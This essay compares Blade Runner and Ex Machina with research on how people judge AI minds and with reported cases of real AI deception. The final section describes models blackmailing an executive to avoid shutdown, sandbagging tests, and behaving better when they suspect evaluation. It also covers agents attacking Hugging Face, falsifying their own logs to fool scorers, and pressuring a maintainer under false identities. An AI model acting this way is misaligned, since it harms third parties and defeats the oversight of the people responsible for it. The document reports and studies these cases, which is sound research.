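Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people of the same age, sex and education, but they can allow only for differences they have measured. Following the same people over time would help more. An article on the National Communication Association's *Exploring How Americans Think about AI* shows why. In a survey of more than 10,000 Americans in December 2022, those who had heard more about AI were slightly more excited about it. The correlation was 0.15, which means that one measure accounted for about 2 per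 cent of the variation in the other. Yet surveys repeated over several years found that the public became better informed about AI and more worried about it. If researchers had assumed from the correlation that hearing about AI makes people excited, they would have expected excitement to grow.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, looked for a link between films and beliefs about AI in a survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. They first compared people by where they learned about AI. Those who learned from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace human jobs, but so were people who learned from the news.

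Nader and colleagues found clearer differences when they asked whether entertainment portrays AI realistically. The percentages below come from the counts in their paper, which exclude neutral answers.

| Belief about real AI | Among people who find the portrayals realistic | Among people who find them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
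| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about AI's future | 83% | 64% |

People who found the portrayals realistic were generally more positive about AI and less likely to mention jobs and surveillance. The lack of attention to jobs and surveillance is consistent with Hermann's complaint that films distract from ordinary harms, but there are several other possible explanations. For example, people who already think they could fall in love with a machine have good reason to call *Her* realistic, since it is about a man who does. Their belief about AI would then explain their opinion of the film, rather than the film explaining their belief.

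The paper's abstract describes the relationship as significant at "p < 0.5", a threshold that chance alone would meet half the time. This looks like a misprint, since the method section gives the usual threshold of 0.05. Nader and colleagues also write that people who find the portrayals realistic are "nearly 4 times more likely" to see themselves in a relationship with an AI, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The percentages are 42 and 15, which makes these people a little under three times as likely.

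The result about taking over the world has a more serious problem. The paper reports a p-value of 0.005, but the printed counts give about 0.19. A gap of five percentage points in a sample of this size could easily be chance. Unless the counts are wrong, the survey does not show that people who find films realistic are more likely to expect a robot apocalypse, although the abstract says they are.

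Nader and colleagues asked about 15 films, series and games, but not *Blade Runner* or *Ex Machina*. Their survey was also done before people could talk to a capable chatbot, when only one in five said they could feel affection for an AI. In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a survey of how people in Britain felt about familiar hopes and fears for AI, many of which are also film plots. The survey helps show what worries people, but not whether films caused those worries, because a fear may be common in films because audiences already had it.

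### The imagination gap

Interviews with a few dozen people can show how people use films when they think about AI, but cannot measure the films' effect on their beliefs. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom studied science, engineering or mathematics. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

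Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction without being asked, although 45 said they didn't like the genre. About a third gave a title instead of a description. Asked to describe a bad future, one student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Some had picked up the plots from friends or internet jokes, and one said that *The Terminator* had influenced him though he had never seen it. This is a serious problem for surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers, because the non-viewers know the stories too.

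Only eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of those mentioned it anyway. Vicsek and Pinter say only that people who feel unaffected by science fiction might still draw on it, and the numbers don't support a stronger claim. The seven may have been right about themselves, because a person can mention *The Terminator* as the quickest way to explain what she means, or to say that it is nonsense.

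The students found bad futures much easier to describe than good ones. They told stories of uprisings, machine dictatorships and people hiding from robots. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare and schools, or resembled the present with more appliances. Several students imagined robots that cooked and washed up. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. Students drew on many films for the bad futures, but only a few mentioned any film, such as *Star Wars* or *Her*, for the good ones.

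The gap is clear in the interviews, but its cause is harder to establish. One student said that a world where everyone is satisfied has less potential for drama. If that is why film-makers avoid happy futures, it may also be why students struggle to describe them. Most people could say more about a house fire than about an uneventful evening at home, and films aren't the reason. To show that films cause the gap, researchers would need to give some people hopeful stories and see whether they then described good futures in more detail.

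The students could picture a disaster, but that did not make them expect one. Most thought science fiction contained some truth, greatly exaggerated, while only two thought it highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. When they accepted that something like the very bad futures might happen, they usually put it 100 to 200 years away. One student said that she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection did not think things would turn out like that.

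Critics of these films mostly fear that the films make people too frightened of machines, but the interviews suggest that they could also make people too relaxed. People who associate machines that deceive their makers with *The Terminator*, and *The Terminator* with the twenty-second century, may conclude that nobody needs to do anything about such machines now. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film, as the audience did at the talk on self-replicating weapons mentioned earlier. A few students had become more favourable to AI because they thought films treated it unfairly.

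By 2024–25, many of the students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they relied less on films than earlier interviewees had. They talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions, which are present-day harms that Bory and colleagues fear films crowd out. The films were still in circulation, so they cannot have done much to keep students from thinking about these harms. However, Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, and the news had changed as well as the technology, so using AI may not be the only cause of the shift.

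The students' views on art changed in the same way. In 2021–22 they often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. Stories like Dick's, which featured an android opera singer in 1968, had apparently not persuaded them otherwise. By 2024–25 this assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over work that only people used to do. Some thought that a fluent chatbot made the films more believable, while others found that using one showed how exaggerated the films were.

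### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would randomly assign about 1,200 young adults who had not seen *Ex Machina* to three film clubs of 400, each watching one film a month for six months. The first club would see films in which machines deceive or attack people, including *Ex Machina* and *Blade Runner*. The second would see films with friendly machines, such as *Robot and Frank*, and the third would see equally absorbing films with no AI. By the formula given earlier, groups of 400 are large enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Six months would give repeated exposure a chance to have an effect.

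The researchers would measure what people picture separately from what they expect, as Vicsek and Pinter did. They would ask everyone to describe a good future and a bad one, and raters who did not know which club each writer belonged to would score the descriptions for detail. They would also ask everyone to estimate the probability of specific events by specific dates, such as an AI system persuading an employee to help it get round a security measure before 2030. They would repeat both measures a year later. Only half of each club would answer the questions before the first film, because answering them could change how people watch the films.

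No experiment can undo its participants' earlier exposure to robot films. If the first club were no more likely than the others to expect a war against machines, that might only mean that all three had absorbed the idea years before. *Ex Machina* is useful here because its danger, a machine that escapes by making its examiner feel sorry for it, is much less familiar than an army of robots. A study could test whether, a year later, people who had seen the film considered that danger more probable than people who had not, or were only better at describing it.

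## Whether people can tell that a machine has a mind

Deckard and Caleb both have to judge a being face to face. Deckard relies on an instrument that is supposed to expose any android, however charming. Caleb has only his own reactions, and Ava wins him over within a week. *Blade Runner* therefore encourages the intuition that some test will catch a machine without feelings, while *Ex Machina* encourages the intuition that people will sense a mind in any machine that imitates one well. Researchers have tested versions of both intuitions.

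### How the Voight-Kampff test works

In Dick's novel, which spells the name Voigt-Kampff, the examiner sticks a disc to the suspect's cheek and shines a narrow beam of light into one eye. The disc detects the widening of blood vessels that makes a person blush, and the beam detects small changes of tension in the eye muscles. The examiner then describes a series of situations, and two needles show how soon and how strongly the suspect's body responds.

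Most of the situations involve harm to an animal, often mentioned in passing. In one, somebody gives you a calfskin wallet for your birthday. In another, your little boy shows you his butterfly collection and the jar he uses to kill them. Rachael's spoken answers are faultless. She says she would report the giver of the wallet to the police and take the boy to a doctor. Deckard pays more attention to the needles. While packing up, he casually mentions that his briefcase is made of human baby skin. The needles swing hard, but a fraction of a second late, which settles the matter because a human would have reacted at once.

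Blade Runner keeps several of the test questions from Dick's novel and concentrates on the eye, which a machine magnifies on a screen. Deckard usually needs 20 or 30 questions to identify a replicant, but he needs more than a hundred to identify Rachael.

Dick also gives his readers reasons to distrust the test. Deckard's superior worries because psychiatrists in Leningrad have warned that psychiatric patients with "flattened affect", who show very little emotion, might fail it. Deckard assumes that all such people are already in institutions. Eldon Rosen exploits the same weakness when he claims that Rachael failed because she grew up on a spaceship and knew little of life on Earth. He is lying, but his objection is a good one, because the questions measure reactions that one society has taught its members. Many of Dick's first readers owned leather wallets and ate oysters, both of which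 the test treats as shocking.

Even an accurate test would be dangerous if the police used it widely, because androids are rare. Suppose the test is right 99% of the time, and the police use it on everyone in a city of 100,000 humans and six androids. They would probably catch all six androids, but they would also misidentify about 1,000 humans, so fewer than 1% of those who failed would be androids. Deckard avoids this problem by testing only suspects, but then much of his accuracy comes from how the suspects were chosen. He can confirm a result with a bone marrow analysis, but only after killing the suspect.

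### Two kinds of empathy

Psychologists distinguish between cognitive empathy, which is knowing what somebody else feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling some of it yourself. A card player who notices that his opponent is frightened and raises the stakes is using cognitive empathy, while a father who winces when his daughter grazes her knee is feeling affective empathy. The two often occur together, but a good confidence trickster needs only cognitive empathy to deceive people.

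Androids in the novel can know that people find a killing jar upsetting. Rachael knows this, which is why her answers are so good. The police think that androids lack affective empathy, but they cannot detect this from answers alone, because anyone who knows the right answer can give it. The examiner therefore looks for an involuntary reaction that comes too quickly for the suspect to have worked it out.

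The Voigt-Kampff test is clever, but it only shows whether a body reacts as most human bodies do. It depends on a connection between blushing and feeling that people know only from human bodies. Androids are organic, and if the Rosen Association built one that blushed at the right moments, it would pass whether or not it felt anything. A human whose facial nerves didn't work might fail while feeling a great deal.

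A chatbot has no body to measure, so the examiner has to judge its words alone, which the inventors of the Voight-Kampff test were trying to avoid.

### Turing tests with current machines

For years, researchers mostly ran a simplified Turing test in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that after five minutes judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and took real people for humans only 67 per cent of the time. The Leningrad psychiatrists in Dick's novel raise a similar problem when they warn that some humans could fail the test used to identify androids.

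A judge in this version can go wrong by calling nearly everyone human. The same two researchers prevented that in a stricter experiment, first released in 2025 and described in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. The 284 participants, who were psychology students and paid online volunteers, played 1,023 five-minute games. The researchers later recruited 205 more people for 15-minute games.

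Some machines received a "persona" prompt, an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The rest were told little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention.

| Machine | Chosen as the human in 5-minute games | Chosen as the human in 15-minute games |
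|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 played a persona, interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study identified the machine considerably less than half the time, worse than random guessing, because they found it more convincing than the real person in the other window. Tripling the length of the conversation did not help, and people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting one. Jones and Bergen did not recruit specialists, though, so people with Deckard's skill at detecting machines may exist.

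In half the games, interrogators asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because the text used to train these models is full of people describing such experiences. Deckard's Voight-Kampff question about the butterflies would therefore reveal very little in a text chat. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, although few tried this and those who did may have been more skilful anyway.

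Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how well a partner matches the interrogator's idea of a human and how badly it matches their idea of a machine. Some people picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. This explains how a machine can seem more human than a real person. It also means that the results could change as people's ideas about machines change.

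Most later studies had similar results, with one important exception. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish, a language and culture that the researchers expected to make imitation harder. Judges reached the right verdict in 17 of 36 games. That met the pass mark the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell human from machine. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real group discussions with ones a language model had written, and picked out the real one 56 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

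Speech is the exception. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that listeners judged no machine voice in English to be human more than 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for human speakers. The systems tested included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer voices may do better. But the study shows that adding a human feature can make a machine less convincing, by giving judges another thing to fault.

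### A test that does catch the machine

Software can identify machines that people mistake for humans. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether various programs could pick the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right in 89.4 per cent of the pairs, compared with 54.6 per cent for the original interrogators.

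Detectors of this kind use a language model to estimate how probable each word is. A passage whose words are nearly all probable is more likely to have come from a machine. Like the Voight-Kampff test, these detectors ignore what the speaker claims and measure something the speaker isn't deliberately controlling. The persona prompt fooled both people and the best language models that Hager and colleagues tried as judges, but it made little difference to GPTZero's results.

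The detector GPTZero identified ELIZA's conversations only 59 per cent of the time, although two of the language models identified them every time. GPTZero was trained to detect patterns in the writing of recent language models, and ELIZA's writing lacks those patterns. It might also miss a new kind of machine, much as the police in Dick's novel fear that the Voigt-Kampff test will miss the Nexus-6.

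The first intuition is partly right, because a test can often expose a machine, at least until somebody builds one that defeats it. But GPTZero tests only where a text came from, so it would presumably flag a language model's messages even if the model had feelings. Deckard treats being an android and lacking empathy as one finding, but for real machines they have to be established separately.

### Kind words from a machine

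In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht asked 556 people in four experiments to judge replies to short accounts of personal experiences. The readers found AI replies more compassionate than human ones, including those from trained crisis-line workers, and still preferred them when they knew which replies came from AI.

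A second set of experiments seems to contradict this. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked more than 6,000 people to describe an emotional situation of their own and sent them replies written by an AI. The researchers told some people that a human had written theirs, and those people found the replies more empathetic and supportive than the others did.

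The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared texts by different writers, and the AI wrote the better texts. Rubin and colleagues varied only the stated author, and people gave an AI less credit for the same words. The difference was greatest for replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. People were more willing to believe that a machine understood them (cognitive empathy) than that it shared their feelings (affective empathy).

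These ratings show that an AI can write what an empathetic person would write, just as Rachael could say what such a person would say, but not that it has either kind of empathy. A reader comparing messages also cannot tell whether the writer would sit up all night with her or remember her next week.

### How many people think AI is conscious?

Researchers have asked about this more directly, usually in terms of subjective experience (there is something it is like to be the system) or sentience (the capacity to feel pleasure or pain). For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The table gives the median answer in each group.

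| Chance that an AI with subjective experience... | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The public was not much more likely than the researchers to think that AI already has subjective experience, and was more likely to think that it never will. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to match a human therapist, but most of the researchers did not. The public's view is close to that of the police in Dick's novel, who assume that nothing without feelings could fake them convincingly for long.

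Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, cites survey work by Anthis and colleagues in which about 20 per cent of American adults said that sentient AI already existed. This is compatible with a median of 5 per cent, because the median would be the same whether the top fifth of respondents answered 20 per cent or 100 per cent.

Survey results also depend on the wording of the question. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) reports a survey by Caviola and Ladak that asked whether AI could ever have feelings. In that survey, 44 per cent of people said never, 31 per cent were unsure and 25 per cent thought it possible. The paper also cites a survey by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis in which only 24 per cent called AI sentience impossible and 38 per cent thought it possible. The two surveys also used different samples, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to wording.

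Ladak and Caviola also asked people to imagine that in the year 2200 they spend an hour on a video call with a new colleague, Emma, who is friendly and seems entirely human. They then learn that Emma is an AI, and that experts all agree she has real feelings. People gave her very low ratings for feelings and other mental states, and 70 per cent rated an ant higher. Ratings rose slightly when people imagined working with her for a year. Giving her a perfectly humanlike robot body or making her an exact digital copy of a human brain also raised them slightly, but neither took her above the ant. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports similar experiments with 3,455 people, in which ratings also rose when participants imagined forming an emotional connection with the AI.

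Caviola contrasts this scepticism with the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which a similar public thought conscious AI more likely than not by 2100. He suggests that people are more open to the idea in the abstract than when they consider a particular case. He may be right, but the two questions also differ. A single conscious machine anywhere would make the survey's prediction true, so someone could consistently expect one by 2100 and still doubt that Emma is conscious. Other changes of wording matter less. Dreksler and colleagues asked some people how likely conscious AI was by a given year and others by which year it would reach a given likelihood, and found no significant difference in the forecasts.

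These studies count against the second intuition, that people will sense a mind in any machine that behaves convincingly as if it had one. Emma behaves exactly as if she had a mind, and hardly any participants were persuaded that she does. But they only read about her. People are bad at predicting their own emotional reactions, and someone who had worked beside Emma for a year might answer differently.

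Caviola describes an experiment in which he and Allen instructed GPT-4 to act as if it were sentient. Participants played a game in which they earned more money by "harming" it, and when they did, it described its pain at length and begged them to stop. Their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 afterwards, on a scale where 100 meant a human capacity. Most participants thought the pleading was pretence. The encounter was short and artificial, unlike Caleb's week with Ava.

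### Attachment without belief

The same participants often declined the extra money rather than harm the AI, even though few thought it could suffer. Many said that harming it was simply wrong, or a sign of bad character. Caviola calls this reluctance, which is fair, but participants still harmed the AI in an average of about 1.8 rounds out of 3.

People can also become attached to something they know is a machine, as *Ex Machina* suggests, and they can do so without clearly believing that it has a mind. Millions of people use companion chatbots such as Replika, and some describe their chatbot as a romantic partner. Many users were distressed when Replika's maker removed its erotic features. Soldiers have held funerals for military robots that nobody mistook for people.

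*Ex Machina* is less reliable about what attachment involves. Caleb comes to care about Ava at much the same time as he comes to think she is conscious, so an audience can easily treat these as one change, but passing the Garland test requires the belief that she is conscious. Caviola mentions that users may regard a companion as real only in the way a fictional character is real. A viewer can cry when Roy Batty dies without believing that he ever lived, and some Replika users may be in a similar position. Other people do believe that a machine is conscious. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who announced that Google's LaMDA was sentient, even sought legal representation for it, according to *Behaviourism's revenge*.

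In *Ex Machina*, Nathan spends years on Ava's face, skin and walk, but much of that work was unnecessary for winning somebody's affection. People grew attached to LaMDA and to early Replika partners, which consisted mostly of text. Having a body has only a small effect on whether people see a mind in a machine. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated a robot dog as having more capacity for experience than any other AI system in the study, but far less than an ant.

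### Why a convincing performance does not settle the question

People have no direct access to one another's experience, so they rely on behaviour, and they seem to manage well enough. There is still reason to want more evidence from a machine, even if that may look unfair. When a person cries out after burning her hand, pain is the best explanation, because she has a body like ours and nobody taught her to cry out by showing her millions of examples. Another possible explanation for a language model's plea for mercy is that its makers trained it to produce the kind of thing that people write, and people write about pain.

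The Bayes factor, which Hou and colleagues used to compare hypotheses, measures how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that a chatbot is conscious, and it then tells you movingly that it is afraid. If a conscious chatbot and an unconscious one trained on the same text would each say this 90 times in 100, the Bayes factor is 1, and you should still think the chance is 5 per cent, however moved you are. The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses the term "gaming problem" for the difficulty that behaviour is weak evidence of sentience in a system that can imitate the behaviour without being sentient.

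A machine's denial that it is conscious is equally weak evidence. Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind but writes in her own name, asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 whether it was conscious. It answered that it was not, and that it had no "self" behind the screen. She thinks this answer very likely came from later training, in which companies steer their models towards safe and neutral replies. The model would probably have answered yes if Google had trained it to.

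Behaviour can also fail to reveal a mind, even in human beings. Some patients with severe brain injuries do not respond to anything, yet brain measurements show signs that they are aware. They would fail any test based on conversation, and perhaps the Voight-Kampff test too.

Brain measurements help with these patients because researchers know which patterns go with awareness in other people. With an AI, researchers can look inside the system for mechanisms that are important in theories of consciousness. According to one theory, a mind is conscious when it has a "global workspace", which makes information available to all its parts at once. An engineer can check whether a system has something like this, and is less likely to be misled by fluent talk.

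The theories disagree, however. *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* describes a range from very liberal theories, on which consciousness is common and fairly easy to produce, to very conservative ones that would probably rule out machines permanently. Comșa notes that a large recent experiment testing two leading theories against each other gave mixed results. She concludes that nobody can currently say whether an AI could be conscious. She wants research on whether it could to continue, but also calls for more work on why people come to see AI as conscious, a question that existing methods can answer. An engineer who found a global workspace in a chatbot would have strong evidence of consciousness on global workspace theory, but not on Anil Seth's view, which ties consciousness to living bodies.

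## Whether real AI systems deceive and escape control as in the films

Nobody yet knows how to establish whether a chatbot is conscious, but it is easier to check whether a machine deceives people or escapes its makers' control. An AI system can deceive in the ordinary sense, whether or not it feels anything, by giving someone false information that helps the system reach a goal. Since 2025 researchers have tested whether real systems will deceive people and how well they persuade them. In 2026 AI agents escaped from several tests and attacked real organisations without being asked to.

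In both films, a single machine or a small group acts on its own behalf, deceives someone kind, and turns on its maker. Ava, who faces replacement, makes Caleb feel sorry for her. Roy Batty, who wants a longer life, reaches Tyrell through the lonely Sebastian, whom Pris has befriended.

### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025, put AI models in a position much like Ava's. Researchers at the American AI company invented a firm called Summit Bridge and gave Claude, Anthropic's own model, control of the firm's email. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Claude found that the firm was about to shut it down and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. The researchers also instructed Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Claude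 often threatened to reveal the affair if the shutdown went ahead.

The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. An explicit rule against blackmail made it less common but did not end it. In a more extreme version, some models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die, though Anthropic called that scenario "extremely contrived".

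Critics say the same of the whole experiment. The blogger Zvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that the writer Nostalgebraist considers this line of research "deeply, offensively unserious". The researchers put the threat and the secret in the same inbox, much as Garland has Caleb's host carry a keycard and get drunk. The 96 per cent figure applies to this staged scenario and is not the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its boss.

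Garland wrote both Ava's situation and her response to it. Anthropic's researchers wrote only the situation, so their results are evidence of what these models did when cornered, but not of how often a model will be cornered. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* suggests measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards drastic action. Researchers could then compare their invented scenarios with the instructions businesses actually give models.

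The experiment also provides the best evidence so far of something like Batty's motive. Some models misbehaved when the firm planned to replace them, even if the researchers had given them no goal that the replacement would interfere with. One would expect this from a system that tries to keep itself running, but also from one that continues a familiar kind of story. Anthropic now partly blames fiction about evil AI for the behaviour.

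According to the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in these tests, although the company does not consider the problem solved. Anthropic says it changed its safety training after the 2025 results, without knowing at first what had caused the failures.

In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside tests, according to a passage that Hou and colleagues reprint. By the next summer it could cite a case (Anthropic, 2026). An AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and one of the library's maintainers rejected the change. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Like the models at Summit Bridge, it tried to coerce a person who stood in its way, though its own survival was not at stake.

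### Good behaviour on camera

Ava behaves differently when Nathan's cameras are off. If real models also behave better when they detect a test, a good test result may not show what they will do elsewhere.

In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was in a test. This does not prove that suspecting a test made the model behave better, because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions. The model may have been more likely to treat the situation as real in runs where it was already heading for blackmail.

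In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user or distorting it. In one test, a model read that its developer would not release it if it did too well at chemistry, and it then answered some of the questions wrongly on purpose. Across the main set of tests, OpenAI's model o3 acted covertly 13 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained it to apply written rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent.

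Part of that improvement may not have been real, because the researchers could not rule out that the trained model had partly become better at recognising tests. The models often wrote, in their reasoning before acting, that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it.

These results support the film's warning that an examiner may see only how a machine behaves while being examined. But drivers who slow down near a speed camera usually have no further plan, and nobody has shown that these models have one, such as escaping during a power cut.

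### Persuasion by weight of facts

Ava's face helps her persuade Caleb. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive a machine can be in writing, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Participants did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

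The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did, and people seemed largely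 unable to tell which claims were false.

Ava relies on Caleb's pity and says little that he could check, while the AI systems had instructions to persuade with information. Emotional skill may still have helped them, since people in the last experiment rated the AI as both more empathetic and more informative than the professional fundraisers it competed with.

The fundraising experiment is also closer to the film because it measured what people did. After the conversation, they decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group.

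Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment there was no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters a great deal for an election campaign but much less in Ex Machina, where Caleb has to change the security system only once. On the other hand, the donations were only a few pence, and nobody in these experiments risked a job or a life. The experiments show that AI can persuade strangers to do small things when someone instructs it to, but not that it would choose to persuade anyone for its own purposes.

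### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest real incident began as a test of hacking skill. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

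METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with an investigator from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, because the flaw in question did not lead to the flag. Agents given these tasks soon worked out the flag by other means. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing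 in the flag.

METR used AI to label why each of 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, with more than one reason allowed per agent. According to the labels, 97 were seeking information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The labels also showed 66 with a broader interest in gaining log-in details or shared computing systems, the closest category to seeking power. None of the categories was a wish to escape from OpenAI. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

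The agents did use deception, mostly against software. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to trick the automated scorer. METR found only rare and fairly weak attempts to mislead people, such as attaching a harmless-sounding description to malicious code.

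Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. One agent refused to take part. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

These findings are limited because OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators.

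### False names and a software maintainer

An incident later in July was more like Ava's approach to Caleb, because the agents tried to deceive a person who controlled access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running two hacking challenges. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code.

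Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as seeing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

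A maintainer decides which changes enter a program that other people rely on, so his approval was useful to the agents, as Caleb's help is to Ava. The agents sought it through social pressure rather than affection, which Ava uses on Caleb. They were trying to solve the challenge that AISI had set them, and no published detail suggests that they had any other use for the maintainer.

More cases came to light in the autumn. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations its agents might have affected. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* reports that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said OpenAI's agents had reached non-public files through the national health insurance system's statistics website. According to The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning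 shot’ about humans losing control*, OpenAI also disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour and warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer".

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a case that looks more like spying. One of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's guess that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. OpenAI said it was uncertain about this, so the case is not evidence for or against any particular motive.

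### The films and the record compared

The table sets the two films beside the two incidents for which investigators have published the most detail.

| | Ava | Batty and his companions | Agents at Hugging Face | Agents in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
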